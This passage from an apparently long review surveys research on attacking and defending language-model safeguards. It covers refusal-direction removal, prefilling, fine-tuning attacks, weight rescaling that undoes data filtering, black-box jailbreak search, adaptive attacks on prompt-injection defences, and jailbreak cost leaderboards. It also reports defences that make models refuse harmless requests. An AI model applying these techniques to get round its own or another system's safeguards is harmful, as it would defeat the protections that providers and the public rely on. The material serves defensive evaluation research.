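Prefilling, which leaves the weights unchanged, had little effect on this model, adding at most nine percentage points. But the attack was weak because Kuo and colleagues used the same short, agreeable opening for every request, and they note that an optimised opening could work better.

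Prefilling raised the rate of harmful answers much more in some of the smaller models. On BeaverTails, the rate rose from 3 to 20 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, and from 1 to 34 per cent for the small Qwen model with SEAM, twice the rate achieved by removing the refusal direction. The Qwen model without SEAM gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of requests under the same attack. SEAM had reduced that model's harmful answers to plain requests from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, but it gave no protection against prefilling.

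Removing the refusal direction had a large effect on SEAM at every size. Kuo and colleagues removed it by editing the weight matrices of one layer at a time. Software can make the same subtraction while the model runs, so the 73 per cent for SEAM should also hold for a frozen model.

The comparison with prefilling is uneven because the attacker had one opening to try but 96 edited models (32 layers, each edited at three strengths). A request counted as answered if any of the 96 models answered it. With one edit picked at random, the rate for SEAM on BeaverTails was 4 per cent. But an attacker can choose edits by first testing them on a few other requests. One edit chosen this way got answers to 58 per cent of BeaverTails requests and 84 per cent of AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, one chosen edit got answers to 8 per cent of requests, and using five raised this to 90 per cent.

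The edited models also kept most of their general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the SEAM model scored 63 per cent before one such edit and 61.5 per cent after.

### How well TAR resisted

TAR held up better than SEAM, but it is unclear how much better because Kuo and colleagues report conflicting figures. Their main results give 62 per cent for TAR on AdvBench and 33 per cent on HarmBench after removal of the refusal direction. Their comparison of attack budgets gives 68 and 77 per cent for what they describe as the same full search, and an appendix repeats these higher figures. The higher HarmBench figure fits the rest of the data better, because five randomly chosen edits already reached 52 per cent and trying all 96 can't do worse than trying five of them. If 77 per cent is right, TAR offered only limited protection on HarmBench.

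The TAR model also answered 29 per cent of HarmBench requests with no attack, compared with 7 per cent for the model without TAR. The paper's abstract describes the safeguarded models as starting below 10 per cent, which isn't true of the TAR model.

A later experiment in the same paper also removes the refusal direction from 8-billion-parameter models and uses requests from BeaverTails, but with a different judge and a separate portion of the test set. The attack success rate rises from 26 to 83 per cent for TAR and from 73 to 98 per cent for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues don't explain the difference. The ranking is the same in both experiments, but TAR stops most of the attacks only in the earlier one.

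TAR's resistance also comes with a loss of capability. The untreated Llama model scored 68 per cent on MMLU, and the TAR version scored 47.4 per cent before anyone attacked it.

### ART: adding the attack to the training

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows the same idea as TAR but simulates a different attack. The software computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It removes the direction there to get a temporary model with weights $\tilde\theta$. The training then lowers

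$$L_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}(f_{\tilde\theta}(y^-),\, y^-) + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $y^-$ is a harmful answer, CE is the usual loss for predicting it and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Lowering $L_{\text{ar}}$ makes the harmful answer less likely even after the removal. A second term rewards the original model for refusing. As in TAR, the software computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

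On a Gemma model with one billion parameters, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration on BeaverTails from 93 to 49 per cent. When Kuo and colleagues added ART to SEAM, the rate fell from 80 to 64 per cent, and when they added it to TAR, the rate fell from 76 to 55 per cent. On the model with no other safeguard, ART also reduced the success rate of prefilling from 20 to 5 per cent, although it never trains against prefilling. A likely reason is that ART lowers the probability of the harmful answer itself and doesn't rely only on the refusal at the start. However, the model with ART alone refused 11 per cent of harmless instructions, having refused none before.

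ART does not replace protection against fine-tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ART alone reduced the success of abliteration from 99 to 65 per cent but left the success of fine-tuning at about 77 per cent. TAR and ART together reduced the success of abliteration to 67 per cent and of fine-tuning to 43 per cent. SEAM alone barely reduced the success of fine-tuning in this test, from 76.6 to 73.4 per cent. That result may understate SEAM's effect, because SEAM is designed to make the fine-tuned model lose its general ability, and Kuo and colleagues report only the harmful answers, not whether that loss occurred.

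Even at the best of these rates, an attacker gets answers to a large share of harmful requests. Kuo and colleagues also didn't try an attack designed against ART, such as one that removes several directions at once.

### TamperBench

The experiments on TAR and SEAM used different models, attacks and judges, so their figures are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on many models. They evaluated 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR. For these models, they used the weights published by the defences' developers.

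The harm scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A score of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean the model answered 74 per cent of requests.

TamperBench used an automated search to try 40 configurations of each of its eight fine-tuning attacks on each model. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result among those that had lost no more than 10 per cent of their original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (a fall from 45 to 40.5 per cent, for example). Without such a limit, the search tends to select attacks that wreck the model. One fully fine-tuned Qwen model scored high on harmfulness, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59 to 18 per cent, so it would have been little use to anyone planning harm.

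Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning that teaches the model to comply whenever a request contains a particular jailbreak phrase, which averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and its LoRA version 0.81. Size did not protect models in a smaller set of tests, where Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 under LoRA fine-tuning.

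TAR again did better than most other defences and again damaged the model. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's 0.88. After malicious attacks it still refused 38 per cent of requests on average, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers that named an option without giving its letter, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24 per cent. This loss of ability may explain part of TAR's lower harmfulness score, since StrongREJECT gives less specific answers a lower score.

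Defences worked better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 training steps and data that was 2 per cent harmful, and tuned each defence against it. Booster, another defence that trains against simulated fine-tuning, reduced the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every model trained with the same approach scored 0.82 or higher. These defences may therefore protect against a customer who fine-tunes carelessly, but not against a determined attacker with a copy of the weights.

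The ninth attack optimises vectors at the input and leaves the weights unchanged. Hossain and colleagues describe its effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as comparatively mild, but they tried only one configuration, taken from earlier work, compared with 40 for each fine-tuning attack. They explain that each run needed seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack.

This seems to conflict with the results of Schwinn and colleagues, whose search for vectors was faster than fine-tuning, but the two comparisons measure different things. Schwinn and colleagues counted the steps needed to find one set of vectors for many requests, while a tester who optimises new vectors for each request has to repeat the search. They also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, while StrongREJECT gives vague answers low scores. TamperBench is strong evidence that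 these models don't withstand fine-tuning, but weak evidence about how well they withstand attacks on a frozen model, especially since it includes no test that removes a refusal direction.

### Which attacker a defence assumes

Developers of newer defences have begun to state more precisely which attacker they have in mind, and their answers differ widely. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, consider only an attacker who trains the model. They assume that the provider can release most weights for anyone to train while keeping a small protected part in place. That part contains a layer that turns an activation vector $h$, written as a row, into

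$$O(h) = (hWh^\top)\,h,$$

followed by a component that reverses the change. The matrix $W$ is fixed and symmetric, and Huang and colleagues choose it so that $hW$ is almost zero for a set of harmful examples. When training sends a gradient back through this layer, every term contains a factor of $hW$. For those examples, almost nothing reaches the earlier weights, so the model can't learn from them. In practice, the software blocks the gradient whenever $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ is at or below a threshold.

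Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of an ordinary Llama 3.1 model on JailbreakBench from 1 to 74 per cent. With the protected layer, the rate stayed at 1 per cent, and it didn't rise in any of the six combinations of model and test set. This is less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues set the threshold to block every harmful example in their reference set, and on two of the three test sets the attacker trained on exactly the examples used to build the layer. On the third, BeaverTails, the threshold also blocked 21 to 31 per cent of harmless examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples that escape the block can gradually undo the protection.

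The layer and its inverse leave the model's answers unchanged by design, so any prompt, prefilled opening or steering vector that worked on the original model should work just as well on the protected one. The block might hinder a search for a soft prompt, because that search also sends gradients back through the network. But if the original model is public, an attacker can run the search there and use the result on the protected version.

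Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, assume almost the opposite attacker. Theirs can read the weights, change activations while the model runs or edit the weights directly, and knows about the defence, but doesn't fine-tune. Such an attacker usually has to estimate the refusal direction from average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The defence edits a few of the model's neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large signal in a decoy direction, at right angles to the refusal direction. For a neuron that reads the strength of refusal as $a$, the decoy signal is proportional to

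$$g_\beta(a) = \beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The signal grows with the square of $a$ when $a$ is large and positive, and nearly vanishes when $a$ is strongly negative. If the true difference between the averages is $(1,0)$ and the decoy adds $(0,10)$, the attacker measures $(1,10)$. The cosine similarity between this and the true direction is only about 0.1, so the attacker mostly targets the decoy.

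On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, removing the estimated direction at run time succeeded on 85.1 per cent of harmful requests without the defence and 1.8 per cent with it. Preparing the defence took about two minutes on one graphics processor. Attackers who measured the direction again after each removal, up to eight times, succeeded on 65 per cent of requests against a version of the defence built for this attack, and on 58 per cent against the best rival defence. An automated tool that searches for effective weight edits reached 18 per cent, down from 88.7. The defence was weaker against PAIR, a text attack that rewords requests, reducing its success rate from 55.1 to 37.5 per cent.

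Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't have the original, unprotected model. That isn't realistic for Llama 3, since anyone can download the original. The defence makes more sense for a developer who never publishes the unprotected version.

The table below compares the defences. The figures in the last column come from different models and test sets, so they can't be used to rank them.

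| Defence | What the assumed attacker does | Result with the weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fine-tunes the released weights | Prefilling raised harmful answers from 5% to 9% |
| SEAM | Fine-tunes the released weights, directly or with LoRA | Prefilling raised harmful answers from 2% to 6%, or from 1% to 34% on Qwen |
| ART | Edits the weights to remove a refusal direction | Prefilling succeeded on 5% of requests, down from 20% without ART |
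| Gradient Immunity | Trains the exposed weights and leaves the protected part alone | No test |
| Decoy Direction Optimization | Changes activations or edits weights, without fine-tuning | Removing a direction succeeded on 1.8% of requests, or 65% after repeated attempts |

An open-weight developer faces all of these attackers, because an attacker with a copy of the model can choose a method the developer didn't test.

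### Removing knowledge and suppressing it

TAR's refusal version, SEAM, ART and the decoy defence all try to stop a model from giving answers that its weights could still produce. Kuo and colleagues conclude that such models will remain vulnerable to simple attacks until developers remove the harmful knowledge itself. If the weights don't contain a fact, removing the refusal or prefilling an agreeable opening can't recover it, though the model may agree to help and then give a wrong answer.

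Unlearning aims at this but may only make the correct answers rarer, as the experiment on the Harry Potter books showed. Filtering is more direct because it keeps the dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

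Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that last step. They argue that how little a model knows and how fast it can learn are separate properties. Their clearest example is a predictor $Z = aX$ whose task is to output $X$, which is either 1 or −1. It is released with $a = 0$, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the right answer. One training step sets $a$ to 1, after which the predictor is always correct.

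They also show that one can speed up learning without changing what a model does. Attention multiplies the outputs of two matrices, so multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the result unchanged, but this rescaling changes how training moves the weights. In the simplest case, a model computes the product $ab$, and a small training step changes this product in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$. That sum is 2 when $a = b = 1$ and about 100 when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast at first, even though it computes the same product.

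Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to the *Deep Ignorance* models and then fine-tuned them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the filtered model appeared resistant only because of how its weights were scaled. The first column supports this, but a model can get the training questions right by memorising them. On new questions, which better test whether a model has regained the knowledge, the rescaled model remained six points behind the unfiltered one. With only three runs per model, that gap is uncertain. Rescaling therefore removes much of filtering's advantage against fine-tuning, and possibly all of it.

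File integrity checks usually miss attacks that leave the weights unchanged, but they would flag a rescaled model because its file no longer matches the original. The rescaled model still gives the same answers as before until someone trains it.

None of this weakens filtering as a defence against attacks on a frozen model. Rosati and colleagues note that their results concern training and don't affect limits on what someone can extract at run time. Filtering may still leave some knowledge in the model, because harmless texts can teach part of what a harmful task requires.

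A soft or hard prompt can also supply content that the weights lack. Filtering removes facts from the weights but leaves the general ability to read a text and reason about it. If an attacker pastes the missing facts into the prompt, a filtered model can in principle summarise them, combine them or apply them to the attacker's situation, unless it also refuses. This could help a lot if the attacker has the right papers but can't follow them, but not if they don't know which facts to paste. An attacker can also connect a downloaded model to a search tool to find the documents.

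Filtering and refusal training therefore protect against different people. Asking a filtered model questions with nothing else in the prompt measures what it can tell someone who has no sources. To measure what it can do for someone who has source documents, the tester has to include them in the prompt and, if the weights are public, remove the model's refusals first.

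## Experiments on hosted models through text alone

Removing a refusal direction or optimising a soft prompt requires a copy of the model, which most users of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini don't have. They can only send text and read the reply, and the provider can put safety classifiers between them and the model. Text attacks on these services still succeed, but how often they succeed and how much work they take vary greatly between providers.

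### Searching without gradients

An attacker who sees only replies can still try a prompt, judge how close the reply came to what they wanted, and use that judgement to choose the next prompt. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, write this search as

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(x,\, M(s,x))\big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $s$ is a system prompt and $M(s,x)$ is the model's reply. $J$ is a judge that scores the reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). This is the same as the universal attack on a frozen model, except that the judge's score replaces the loss.

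*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a search into four steps: propose some prompts, score the replies, select the prompts that did best, and update the method that proposes the next ones. In one version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The grades let the attacker tell which failed prompts came closer to working. If the attacker recorded only success or failure, the search would be little better than guessing until the first success.

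Shamsi and colleagues ran the search with free software that developers use to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. Optimising on 150 harmful requests raised the average danger score from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, from 0.22 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 0.65 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The starting prompt already told the model to always answer, which may be why Gemini began so high. The attack needs control of the system prompt, which developers have through a programming interface but chat users usually don't. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the rise could come from replies that score well without being more dangerous, although the researchers read 25 replies and agreed with the scores.

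### What a fixed list of attacks misses

Many developers test a defence against a published list of attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers have since been able to train on these attacks or block their wording, so a defence that stops the whole list may also stop similar new attacks, or it may stop only the listed ones.

A fixed test can reveal little about a defence, as the attacks by Nasr and colleagues on GPT-5 Mini show. They used AgentDojo, which tests an AI agent on simulated emails, files and chat messages, with hostile instructions placed in the material it reads. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. Their search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases, and the median number of queries to the first success in those cases was 58. A developer who added a defence to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the standard attack would have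 measured a success rate of zero both before and after adding it.

Fixed tests can also miss large differences between models. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for their resistance to two fixed sets of jailbreaks and to PAIR, which adapts to the model's answers. On the fixed sets, Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored about 95 or higher. Under PAIR, Claude scored 96, Grok 38 and Gemini 20.

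The success rate of an attack also depends on how many messages it uses. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared 15 hosted models and found that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18 per cent of the time with a single message and 73 per cent with several. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was 35 percentage points lower with several messages than with one. A provider that tests only one kind of conversation therefore can't infer how well its model will resist attacks in the other.

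### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers concern jailbreaks. The other ten concern prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads on a user's behalf.

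The researchers used four kinds of attacker. A gradient method, which needs the model's weights, was the least reliable, and they tried it only on RPO. In a reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training wrote prompts and learned from their scores. It had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each case, and could read the section of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. A search attack evolved a pool of prompts over at most 800 queries. The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people competing online for $20,000 in prizes.

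The table gives success rates for the automated attacks. Where the researchers tested a defence with several models, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of defence | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate classifier that screens text | Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
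| A hidden check the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON 89%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

The Data Sentinel figure is slightly different because it measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. In tests with Llama 3.3, secrecy gave MELON only a little protection, since the search beat it in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker didn't know it was there and in 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

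PIGuard resisted attacks best among the classifiers, but it reduced the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with search software in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the software succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the software had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

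These results are strong evidence against the original evaluations but weaker evidence about what an ordinary user can do to a hosted model, because some of the automated attackers used more than text. The reinforcement learning attack on the two jailbreak defences was scored partly on the probability the model gave to harmful text, and the search attack on the classifiers received their confidence scores. Providers rarely show users either number. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could fail and did not try to measure how hard it was to break.

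They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a large provider combines several. They came closest to a layered system when they put a second defence around MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and the search still succeeded in 64 to 99 per cent of cases. But a production system may add classifiers on both the input and the output, trained on attacks the public hasn't seen, and the provider can change them or close the attacker's account during the search.

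If three filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. An adaptive attacker searches for the attacks that get through, and will find one sooner if the filters share a blind spot. Only an attack on the whole system can show how much harder the filters make this search.

Another reason not to apply the figures to requests about biological weapons, for example, is that many of the successful injections asked for harmless-looking actions, such as adding a person to a chat channel. A classifier can't block those without blocking ordinary work, whereas instructions for making a weapon are easier to recognise by their content. The study also leaves out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues explain that their attack is bound to fail against these defences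 in most of the chosen scenarios, though such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Determined attackers seem to break most defences eventually, so it is more informative to measure the resources needed to break one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to do this in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public papers, code and forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The researchers sent the attacks to hosted models along with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

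In these experiments, an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain. To save money, each attack was tried first on eight of a domain's 72 requests, then on 24 others if it succeeded on at least half of the eight, and on all 72 only if it got that far. A reply counted as a success if GPT-5.4 mini rated it compliant and relevant and found that it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request.

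| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the tester | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Plain requests alone would have revealed only part of this. Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 showed some weakness even then, giving a harmful answer to 15 of the requests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a harmful answer to only one, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol.

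The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. When the number found is zero there is no such average, so the $14,200 comes from a different calculation. It imagines an attacker who works through the random attacks one at a time, tests each on $K_1 = 8$ requests, and runs the full $K = 103$ only on those that succeed at least half the time. The expected cost is

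$$\bar c\,\big[K_1 + \bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\cdot \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of a query and $\bar s$ is the share of attacks that pass the first test. $|V|$ is the number of attacks in the pool, and $w_v$ is the probability that attack $v$ passes both tests. $R$ is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea. Suppose a query costs 2 cents, a tenth of the attacks pass the first test, and one in fifty passes both. The attacker then sends 17.5 queries per attack on average and goes through 50 attacks, which comes to 875 queries and $17.50. If $R$ is 2, the cost doubles to $35.

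If every attack fails, the sum in the formula is zero and the cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the sum with about 3. They do so because, if 3 in every 1,000 attacks worked, 1,000 attacks would all fail only 5 per cent of the time, so after 1,000 failures one can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 3 in 1,000. The resulting lower bound on the cost depends on how long FAR.AI searched. It is $14,200 for all four models wherever the search found nothing, and a longer search that also found nothing would have raised it. So the figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

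For the two weaker models, the fuller formula gives higher prices than the simple average. Depending on the domain, they are $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the cheap first test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and as much as $6,200 for Gemini in the cyber domain. The often-repeated hundredfold gap between the best and worst models therefore depends on the attacker's method, but Timm and colleagues found the same ranking at every setting they tried.

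### Biology, where all four models held

FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. It overlooked this in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), when it wrote that $58 had bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. In fact, $58 is the price of an attack that works in at least one domain. The announcement also gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, presumably using the simple average, since the fuller formula gives $206.

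Separate filters probably explain some of the difference. When Timm and colleagues sent plain biological requests, Gemini's service rejected at least 97 per cent of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok's rejected more than 80 per cent. Neither service rejected any requests about explosives or cyberattacks at this stage. Early rejection doesn't fully explain the difference, because Grok's service also rejected 39 per cent of chemical requests and was still easy to jailbreak there, while OpenAI's rejected almost none and yielded no universal jailbreak.

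The judge's errors may also have hidden some biological successes. It missed a third of the biological jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, and at that rate an attack that worked on every request would score about 67 per cent, below the threshold. But the tester's attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5, so the newer model is probably more resistant.

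### FAR.AI's own caveats

FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a floor. A model with no universal jailbreak has resisted these particular attacks, but FAR.AI does not certify it as secure. The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues deliberately used 1,500 fixed attacks and left adaptive ones for later because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed ones stop making progress. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

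The zeros are weak evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure, because fixed attacks are the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues warn about. FAR.AI's combinations are new, but the models' developers had access to the same public sources. A universal jailbreak of either model might cost a skilled attacker less than $14,200, or there might be none at any price. The leaderboard is much better evidence about Grok and Gemini, since a successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable even if the test is weak.

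The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They cover the queries but not the time it took to build the toolkit, so a beginner would spend more. Timm and colleagues offer them as a relative measure of difficulty for attackers without the software, not as market prices.

The automated judge missed 23.6 per cent of the replies that human labellers counted as successes and wrongly accepted 2.3 per cent of those they counted as failures, so the success counts are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues cite recent evidence that jailbroken frontier models keep their abilities, but their own figures show only that the models gave specific, relevant answers to requests they should have refused. Experts disagreed about whether some of the chemical and explosives requests might have legitimate uses.

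### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured in minutes

FAR.AI had already tested a weaker case in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own servers. The model refused every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks then succeeded on almost all of these requests.

| What the attacker controls | Success rate | Attacker's time |
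|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 100% | 15 minutes |
| The user's message and the system prompt | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Both of these and the start of the answer (prefilling) | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The attack that needed the least access was also the quickest and the most successful. Struppek and colleagues reused a jailbreak that someone had published on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one without any change. The 15 minutes therefore cover only the time it takes to reuse a known jailbreak, not the work of finding one.

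DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so DeepSeek could block the published attack on its own servers but not in copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI used the weakness itself by having a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write most of the harmful requests for the leaderboard.

### Gray Swan's figures for newer models

The models on FAR.AI's leaderboard date from July 2026 or earlier. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, includes results for models released in November. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon.

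| Model | Released | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also held a public contest from 16 to 27 November. The success rate of attempts ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 succeeded at least once.

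Comparing these rates with FAR.AI's prices can't show whether GPT-6.2 Sol is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two kinds of figure measure different things. For example, two models could each fail on 2 per cent of attempts in different ways. With the first, 2 per cent of attacks work on every request and the rest never work. With the second, every attack works on 2 per cent of requests. Gray Swan's measure would give both models the same score, but FAR.AI would find a universal jailbreak of the first after about 50 attacks and would never find one of the second.

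Even with a low success rate per attempt, an attacker may eventually succeed. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 51 per cent chance of at least one success at Astra's chemical rate and a 95 per cent chance at Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and some give up. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, at least one attacker beat a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro defended by MELON, although only 0.4 per cent of submissions succeeded.

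Success rates from contests also depend on who takes part. In the same contest, 9.3 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent succeeded with it. A filter that can only block text is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the two groups probably differed in skill or practice. Comparisons within a single Gray Swan benchmark are more reliable, and there Neon's chemical rate is about four times Astra's.

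One-off successes can matter even without a universal jailbreak, because someone planning a single attack may need only a few answers. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first, but the testers went on to obtain information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate.

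### Robustness as a cost

The results make more sense if robustness is a matter of degree. Nearly every model can be broken, so a pass-or-fail standard would not distinguish Grok 4.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the effort required differs widely and fairly consistently. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

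A model's resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend more on what its developer spends on safeguards than on how capable it is. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results of Anthropic and OpenAI to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The previous models from both companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. But newer models are not always more resistant, as random attacks yielded more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 did better in biology.

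Someone seeking dangerous information can use whichever model is cheapest to attack, as long as it can supply that information. If a provider raises the cost of attacking its model from $58 to $14,000, attackers may just switch to another model that is nearly as capable. The increase is still useful for the most capable models, where strong safeguards matter most, because those models can help with tasks that others can't.

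Cost has its own weaknesses as a measure. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, as happened with DeepSeek, anyone can use it for free, so the cost of finding it is irrelevant until the provider blocks it. A government can easily afford a sum that would discourage a lone amateur. The dollar figures also leave out the risk of getting caught, which may be considerable for someone who sends a hosted model thousands of requests about weapons, depending on what the provider monitors.

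A price also doesn't measure how serious a particular break is. An attack can pass FAR.AI's test by working on three quarters of the requests in one domain while a classifier still stops the most dangerous ones, and an attack that fails the test can still extract an important answer. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 yielded nothing in July, but there had been a dispute over a jailbreak of the model a month earlier.

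## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government responded to a report of a jailbreak with restrictions so broad that the company switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July 2026 with a new safety classifier. It has described no change to the model itself, so both the attack and the fix appear to have left the weights unchanged.

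### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to all its customers and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using advanced models to secure important software. At launch Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) repeats that the two share a model. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos 5 doesn't. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar.

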